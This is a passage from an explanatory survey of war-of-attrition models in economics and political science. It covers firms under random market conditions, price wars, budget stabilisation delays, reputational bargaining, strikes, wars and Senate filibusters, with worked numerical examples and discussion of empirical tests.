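The five-week figure comes from the model, since the yearbooks show only roughly when a cinema closed. It also assumes that cinemas in the same county differed only in their hidden costs. The model predicted the exact number of closures in 83 per cent of the counties with one cinema, but in only 59 per cent of those with two or three, where the wars of attrition would have taken place. So the evidence that cinemas stayed open longer than was best for the industry is stronger than the evidence about how much of that time they spent trying to outlast each other. Society also gained something from the delay, because filmgoers had more cinemas to choose from.

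### When profits rise and fall

The cinemas in this model know how demand will fall, but in many industries conditions may also improve. In *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021) study two firms whose profits fluctuate at random, as oil producers' profits do with the price of oil. The firms earn the same while they share the market but would get different amounts by leaving, for example by selling their assets.

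If a firm expected its rival to stay for ever, it would leave once market conditions fell to a certain threshold. This threshold is higher for the firm that would get more by leaving. In one equilibrium, that firm leaves the first time conditions fall to its threshold, and the other never leaves. If the firms are similar enough, there is another equilibrium with the roles reversed. In either case, both firms know in advance who will leave, and they never both stay once conditions have fallen below both thresholds.

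For a real fight, both firms would have to randomise. Suppose a firm could sell its assets for l, earns π a year while it shares the market, and would be worth w if its rival left. If the interest rate is r, staying costs it rl − π a year. It is indifferent if the rival leaves at the rate

(rl − π) / (w − l).

Suppose a firm has assets worth $10 million, earns a profit of $0.4 million a year and would be worth $16 million after winning. With interest at 10 per cent, the exit rate is 10 per cent a year.

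Both firms would have to randomise between staying and leaving under the same market conditions, but unequal exit values make this impossible. As conditions worsen, the firm with the higher exit value is the first to want to leave. Its rival is still certain to stay at that point, so the firm gains nothing by waiting.

When conditions worsen steadily, as they can in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, the rival can have a positive chance of leaving at the exact moment when conditions reach its own level, which makes waiting for that moment worthwhile. But when conditions fluctuate continuously, they cross the same level again and again within any short period. A fixed chance of leaving at each crossing would add up to certainty, so the rival would leave at once and there would be no fight.

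*Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) shows that firms can still randomise in a different way. For example, a firm might leave at random, but only while conditions are within a narrow band around a particular level. Halving the width of the band and doubling the exit rate inside it hardly changes the firm's chance of leaving over the next month. In the limit of repeating this, the firm leaves only when conditions are exactly at that level, though they may cross it many times before the firm leaves. Georgiadis and colleagues had excluded such behaviour with a technical restriction on exit rates.

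In the equilibrium that Décamps and colleagues construct, the firm with the lower exit value randomises between staying and leaving when market conditions fall to the level at which it would leave if its rival were sure to stay. The other firm stays even when conditions are below its own such level, and leaves for certain only if they become worse still. Both firms can therefore stay in the market when their combined payoff would be higher if one of them left.

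This equilibrium could be tested with share prices. Whenever conditions reach the level at which one firm might leave, that firm's value falls to what its assets would sell for, while its rival's value peaks. Décamps and colleagues therefore predict that the two share prices will move in opposite directions during a war of attrition. They accept that they have added equilibria to a game that already had too many. But *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2024) gives an example in which no pure-strategy equilibrium exists, so firms have to randomise.

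### When one firm's gain is the other's loss

Fights arise more easily if changes in the market help one firm and hurt the other. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) gives the example of two ride-sharing companies in a price war. Neither knows how its market share will change or how much capital it will be able to raise.

Suppose two companies compete in a city that is worth $30 million to whichever one remains. When their market shares are equal, each loses $1 million a month. Every percentage point that one takes from the other reduces its monthly loss by $100,000 and increases the other's by the same amount. The shares move at random, typically by two points a month, and don't tend to return to equality.

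In equilibrium, a company gives up once it has lost about five points of market share. Until then, both keep fighting rather than randomising, because each has a good enough chance that its luck will turn. Starting from equal shares, the fight lasts 6.4 months on average, and either company may win. If the shares never changed and both companies randomised, it would last 15 months.

Gieczewski proves that such an equilibrium is unique. A company that gained more than ten points would make money even during the price war, so it would never leave, and a rival that had fallen far enough behind would have to give up. Each company's behaviour at these extremes affects what the other should do when the gap is slightly smaller, and so on towards the middle. The proof assumes that market shares do not tend to drift back to equality, and that either a company far enough ahead makes money during the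 war or one far enough behind has to leave, for instance through bankruptcy.

A company with lower costs or more to gain is more likely to win, unlike in the mixed equilibrium of the basic game. If market shares change extremely slowly, the company with the lower ratio of cost to prize wins immediately. In this example, evenly matched companies still fight, but for 7.5 months on average, half as long as when they randomise.

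Georgiadis and colleagues get different results because their model lets the size of the market fluctuate. This affects both firms alike, so bad luck never changes which firm will leave first. Gieczewski lets market shares fluctuate, so each firm can hope to end up as the stronger one. When both size and shares vary, Gieczewski finds that the equilibrium is still unique and either firm may leave first. The absence of fights therefore seems specific to markets in which luck affects both firms alike.

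Two firms may stay in a losing market because neither knows the other's costs, or because each hopes its luck will change. The two cases can look the same from outside, but credible financial accounts could end the first contest at once and should make no difference to the second. Takahashi's estimates cover only hidden costs, so they cannot show how many cinemas stayed open in the hope that business would improve.

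### When the money runs out

A firm may also leave because it runs out of money. If each firm knows how much money the other has, the one that would run out first should leave at once, as Ann did when Ben knew her limit. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* (Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu, 2023) covers the case where each firm knows only its own budget.

A firm with little money then has a reason to bluff. Suppose half of all firms have large budgets, and half of those with small budgets give up within six months. A firm that is still fighting after six months has a large budget with probability two-thirds, so its rival has more reason to leave. In the equilibrium that Huangfu and colleagues select, players with more resources always fight. Those with fewer try to build a reputation for having more, and may fight until they run out.

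Private budgets often make the outcome more unequal than the budgets themselves. Widening the gap between budgets can lengthen or shorten the fight, depending on how unequal they already are.

Huangfu and colleagues mention two price wars that ended differently. Best Buy and Circuit City, two American electronics retailers, competed on price for more than ten years before Circuit City went bankrupt and left the market. British Satellite Broadcasting and Sky TV competed for two years and then merged, which firms in these models cannot do.

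## Does it explain delay in bargaining, politics and war?

Governments put off budget reforms for years, and strikes and wars drag on. Economists and political scientists often explain such delays by supposing that neither side knows how long the other can hold out. If two sides that can talk to each other could both foresee who would give in and on what terms, they could agree to those terms immediately and avoid the losses of a war of attrition.

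### Who will pay for a budget reform?

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) ask why governments let deficits and inflation continue when everyone agrees that both must end. In their model, two groups, such as business and labour, must share a tax rise that would close the deficit. The group that gives in first pays more than half of the new taxes. Until one gives in, the government covers part of the gap by borrowing and the rest by harmful means such as printing money. Each group knows how much the resulting inflation hurts itself, but not how much it hurts the other.

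Suppose the government needs $10 billion a year and raises all of it through inflation, which takes $5 billion from each of two groups. Inflation also does each group damage of θ times $10 billion a year, where only the group itself knows its θ. A reform would end this damage, but the losing group would pay $7 billion a year and the winning group would pay $3 billion.

A group with a θ of 0.5 loses $10 billion a year while it waits, so it would save $3 billion a year by conceding. If the other group conceded instead, the first group would save a further $4 billion a year for ever, which is worth $80 billion at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The first group should therefore wait as long as the other group's hazard rate is above 3/80, or 3.75 per cent a year.

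More generally, let r be the interest rate and γ the share of the gap that the government covers by harmful means instead of borrowing. A group concedes when the other's hazard rate has fallen to

γr(θ + ½ − a) / (2a − 1).

The groups that suffer most concede first. A group whose θ is below a − ½ never concedes, because inflation hurts it less than losing would. Alesina and Drazen think this fits France, which dealt with its deficit in 1926, when inflation was high, but failed to do so in the 1930s, when prices were falling.

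Both groups hold out longer when the burden is more unequal. In the table, θ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, and the other numbers are the same as in the example.

| Loser's share of the new taxes | Average delay (years) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 7.7 |

Alesina and Drazen treat the loser's share as a rough measure of how polarised a country is. Anything that makes inflation easier to live with also lengthens the delay. If linking wages to prices reduced every θ by 0.2, the average delay when the loser's share is 70 per cent would rise from 4.5 years to 6.1.

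Borrowing has a similar effect. If the government borrowed half of what it needed, the average delay would double to nine years, even though the debt would grow. A larger debt raises the cost of waiting, but it raises the gain from winning in the same proportion, so neither group has a reason to concede sooner.

The model also implies that if inflation hurts the poor most, they give in first and pay the larger share of the new taxes.

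### Do governments behave this way?

France after the First World War is Alesina and Drazen's main example. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. The Conservatives and the Socialists both opposed the plan. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fall mostly on the poor, and the Socialists wanted a tax on wealth. Nothing was done for eighteen months, while inflation rose and speculators bet against the franc. In 1926 Raymond Poincaré closed the deficit with a programme much like the one he had proposed in 1924. It raised indirect taxes and cut the rates paid by the richest. Britain, where the Conservatives were dominant, dealt with its post-war deficit quickly.

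We would expect such repeated proposals in a war of attrition, because the loser eventually accepts terms it once refused. But Alesina and Drazen got the idea for the model from these cases, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) tested the theory on a large sample of countries. They found governments were more likely to end large deficits and high inflation during a crisis and just after taking office. Strong governments, such as those in presidential systems or with a large majority in the legislature, were also more likely to do so. International Monetary Fund programmes had a weak effect at best.

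These results fit the model, since opponents lose more by continuing to block a reform when the government is strong. They would also fit a simpler theory in which governments act when they have the votes and can no longer avoid it. As Alesina and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence on crises is also hard to interpret because a country without a crisis may have nothing to stabilise. Drazen and Easterly tried to address this by testing whether the worst-performing countries later overtook others. They found this pattern for inflation, but not for budget deficits or growth.

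According to Alesina and colleagues, the model implies that the passage of time alone makes a reform more likely. They knew of only one earlier paper that explicitly tested the model. In it, Hamann and Prati (2002) studied inflation above 40 per cent a year and found no such effect. Alesina and colleagues accept Hamann and Prati's explanation that countries may adapt to inflation, for example by linking wages to prices, which prolongs the contest.

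However, the finding is less damaging than it seems, because the hazard rate in the 1991 model falls over time, as it does in the earlier contests with private values. In the example with a 70 per cent share, each group's hazard rate starts at about 16 per cent a year and falls towards 4 per cent.

### Why stick to an unreasonable demand?

Alesina and Drazen take the loser's share as given, so their model does not explain why neither group proposes an equal split, which would end the delay at once. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul gave a possible explanation in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). They supposed that each bargainer has some chance of being committed to a fixed demand and refusing anything less. The other bargainers are rational, but they can pretend to be committed.

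A rational bargainer who softens her demand reveals that she is rational. Her opponent may still be committed to his demand, and even if he is not, he can pretend to be until she gives in, so she has no reason to delay. To avoid this, rational bargainers imitate committed ones. Each side then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's, which makes the negotiation a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul showed that this happens regardless of the order in which the two sides make offers, as long as they can make them often enough.

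*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) restates the solution for two sides that make equal demands. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide, each insists on $60, and both discount the future at 10 per cent a day. If Ann concedes, she gets $40, so waiting another day costs her about $4. If Ben concedes, she gets $60, which is $20 more. She is indifferent between conceding and waiting if Ben concedes at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 per day, and Ben is indifferent if she concedes at the same rate.

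Because only rational bargainers concede, each side looks more likely to be committed the longer it stays. A side's reputation is the probability that it is committed, and it grows at a rate of 20 per cent a day. Suppose Ann's reputation starts at 10 per cent and Ben's at 5 per cent. Ann's would reach 100 per cent after 11.5 days and Ben's after 15. But both must reach 100 per cent at the same moment, since no rational bargainer should wait for a rival who is sure never to concede.

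Ben's reputation therefore has to catch up at the start, which happens if he concedes immediately with probability one half. Of every 100 people in Ben's position, five are committed. If 50 of the rational ones concede at once, five of the remaining 50 are committed, so Ben's reputation rises to 10 per cent.

Half of all negotiations then end immediately. Of the rest, 99 in 100 end within 11.5 days, taking 2.4 days on average. In the remaining 1 in 100, both sides are committed and never agree. In present value, a rational Ann gets $50 on average and a rational Ben gets $40.

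Only the ratio of the two reputations affects Ben's chance of conceding at the start. If Ann had one chance in 1,000 of being committed and Ben one in 2,000, he would still concede at once half the time, though the contest could last up to 34.5 days. Because Ann and Ben concede at the same rate, immediate concession does not become almost certain as never-conceding types become rarer, as it did when the two sides valued the prize differently.

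Ann and Ben concede at different rates if their demands differ. Suppose each has a reputation of 1 per cent, and Ann asks for only $55 while Ben still insists on $60. Ben gives up more by refusing her terms, so to keep him indifferent between waiting and conceding, Ann must concede at a rate of 0.30 per day, compared with his 0.27. Her reputation therefore grows faster, and Ben has to concede at once 40 per cent of the time. Ann gets $46 on average, whereas she would have got $40 by insisting on $60.

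This advantage is limited, because a modest demand becomes weaker evidence of commitment the more often rational bargainers copy it. The advantage still brings the two sides' demands closer together. Abreu and Gul found that if bargainers can imitate a wide enough range of committed types, delay disappears as those types become very rare, and two equally patient sides split the money evenly. Long delays require a real chance that someone is stubborn, as they do in Myatt's work.

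Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite two studies as evidence that this chance is not negligible. Embrey and colleagues (2015) ran a version of the game in a laboratory. Participants responded to the possibility of stubborn opponents, but they made more aggressive demands and fought for longer than the theory predicted. Backus and colleagues (2020) found that only about a third of negotiations on eBay's Best Offer system ended in immediate agreement, and many ended without a deal. The eBay data show that delay is common, but they don't show that a desire to look committed causes it.

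### One bargainer and several opponents

Governments and large companies often negotiate with several parties at once. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player with two opponents that is either committed against both or rational against both. In their model, everyone can see when someone concedes.

Suppose a company negotiates with two unions over $100 million each, with the same demands and discount rate that Ann and Ben had at first. One union has a reputation of 8 per cent, the company 3 per cent and the other union 2 per cent. If the company gives in to either union, it reveals that it is rational and must give in to the other immediately. Conceding to both would bring it $80 million in total, so each day of delay costs it $8 million.

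The stronger union waits at first. Because the weaker union's concession would gain the company only $20 million, the company stays only if that union concedes at 0.4 per day, twice the usual rate. The weaker union's reputation then grows twice as fast as the company's. For both to reach 8 per cent at the same time, the company must concede at the start with probability 25 per cent, so that its reputation rises to 4 per cent if it does not concede. After three and a half days the three reputations are equal, and from then on everyone concedes at the usual rate.

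| | Average payoff if the negotiations are separate and private ($ million) | Average payoff if they are linked and public ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Stronger union | 52.5 | 47.9 |
| Weaker union | 40.0 | 45.0 |

In a separate negotiation, the weaker union, rather than the company, would concede at the start a third of the time. The union gains from linking the negotiations because the company is also fighting a tougher opponent. If the negotiation with the stronger union were worth $300 million, the company would concede at the start 47 per cent of the time.

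Linking the negotiations makes no difference if the company's reputation is at least as high as both unions'. But if each union can see only that the other has settled, not who gave in, the company does worse still, because any settlement makes the company look less committed. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that the model could explain why small creditors sometimes get very good terms from a government in debt, though they do not test this on data.

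### Strikes

During a strike, the company loses sales and the workers lose wages until one side accepts the other's terms. John Kennan and Robert Wilson (1989) considered the war of attrition, among other models of bargaining with private information, as a way to interpret strike data.

One way to tell these models apart is to compare wages after long and short strikes. In a symmetric war of attrition, either side may be the one to give in, however long the strike has lasted, so longer strikes should not systematically end in lower wages. In a screening model, the union gradually lowers its demand to find out how much the company can afford, so longer strikes should end in lower wages.

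The basic game with private values also predicts at least a brief strike in nearly every negotiation, but most wage talks end without one. Abreu and Gul's version fits this better because it allows many disputes to end at the start.

### Wars

In a war, one side may be defeated before it decides to give up. *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* (Asako, 2015) studies conflicts in which only one side can be defeated this way, such as a state fighting a terrorist group. The state does not know how hard the group is to defeat. In the escalation models discussed earlier, by contrast, disaster strikes both sides.

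Suppose a state is fighting a group that is equally likely to be weak or strong. Winning is worth 10 to each side, and fighting costs each of them 1 a month. The state defeats a weak group at a rate of 20 per cent a month and a strong one at 5 per cent. At first the average rate is 12.5 per cent, so fighting brings the state an expected 1.25 a month, which is more than it costs, and the state fights. The longer the group survives, the more likely it is to be strong. After 4.6 months the average rate has fallen to 10 per cent, so the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost. The state then gives up, even though the group could never have defeated it.

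If fighting costs the group 2 a month instead of 1, the state gives up sooner, after 3.5 months. Weak groups now often surrender immediately, so a group that does fight is more likely to be strong. Asako also finds equilibria in which the group always surrenders at once, so the model shows only that a state might lose in this way.

Other states may join a war, so Robert Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) adds a third party to a contest between two sides with private information. The third party cares who wins, would rather be on the winning side if it joins, and may gain or lose from the fighting itself. Its decision affects how long the other two hold out and also depends on their behaviour. Powell warns that this makes it hard to measure the effect of intervention. If outsiders tend to join the side that was going to win anyway, for example, simply comparing wars with and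 without intervention will exaggerate how much they helped.

Briffa asked whether states, like animals, might give up when they reach their own limits. He used records from the Correlates of War Project on 44 wars between 1823 and 2003, leaving out wars between coalitions and those without a clear winner. He compared the states on five measures of their power when they entered the war, including the size of their armed forces and an index that combines military, industrial and population figures. On each measure, stronger states were more likely to win.

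Wars lasted longer when the loser was stronger, according to both the index and the size of the armed forces. They also lasted longer when the winner was stronger. This rules out mutual assessment by the test from animal contests.

But the length of a war was more closely related to the winner's power than to the loser's, so the pattern does not quite match self-assessment either. In most animal contests the loser's strength matters more. Briffa suggests that losers may fight to their limit while winners continue longer than they need to, perhaps to deter future attacks.

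The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only 44 wars. The winner's and loser's power were correlated, so Briffa analysed them separately, and the apparent effect of one side's power may partly reflect the other's. Two of the five measures of power, energy use and urban population, had no clear link to the length of the war for either side. Powerful states may also fight over larger stakes or farther from home, which could lengthen wars whatever rule the loser follows.

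### Can hidden resolve explain any delay?

Boehmke and colleagues list applications of the model to deterrence, terrorism, coalition governments and budget negotiations. Most of these rely on how much each side is willing to endure, which researchers cannot observe. After a long dispute, it is easy to say that both sides must have been determined.

The mathematics gives this objection some support. In the symmetric game with private values and a constant cost of waiting, each side's hazard rate is the cost of waiting per unit of time divided by the value of the prize to the contestants who are leaving. Suppose that continuing disputes end at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a month at first and 20 per cent later. Each side then concedes at half those rates, or 0.2 and then 0.1 per month. A researcher can conclude that those who left early valued the prize at five months' waiting costs and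 those who left later at ten. Some distribution of values will fit any steadily falling hazard rate in this way. A rising rate would contradict this version of the model, but a rising cost of waiting could explain it, as it can in the basic game.

To make the theory testable, political scientists have restricted what players can hide from each other. Boehmke, Dion and Shipan (2021), in *A duration estimator for a continuous time war of attrition game*, use a model with a fixed time limit in which each player is either strong or weak, and strong players never quit. The model predicts a particular hazard rate, and the researchers choose the parameters that make the observed lengths of contests most likely.

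Dion, Boehmke and colleagues (2016), in *The Filibuster as a War of Attrition*, used such an estimator to study the US Senate, where a minority can hold up a bill by prolonging debate. If holding out reveals information about resolve, the lengths of filibusters should come from a specific mixture of processes. Dion and colleagues found this mixture and concluded that filibusters have always conveyed information and still do. They argue that the model also explains why filibusters became more common after the Senate made it easier to end debate by a vote. Their test is stronger than fitting an unrestricted distribution of values, but they still infer resolve from the length of the contest and assume that there are only two types.

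Those who use the model also reply that even if we cannot see resolve, we can often see things that should change how long contests last, such as how unequally a reform would spread its burden. Alesina and Drazen argue that the alternatives explain less. Saying that countries wait until things get bad doesn't explain why they wait when they can see the trouble coming. And many reforms follow no obvious change in circumstances, which is hard to explain if outside shocks bring about reform.

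Still, a reform that follows no visible change supports the theory only if we have other evidence that the sides were waiting each other out. It would help to measure each side's resolve independently of the contest. Langlois and Langlois (2009), whose work Briffa discusses, used the share of a state's population serving in its armed forces as a sign of the costs it was willing to bear. They found that this share affected the opponent's decision to give up.
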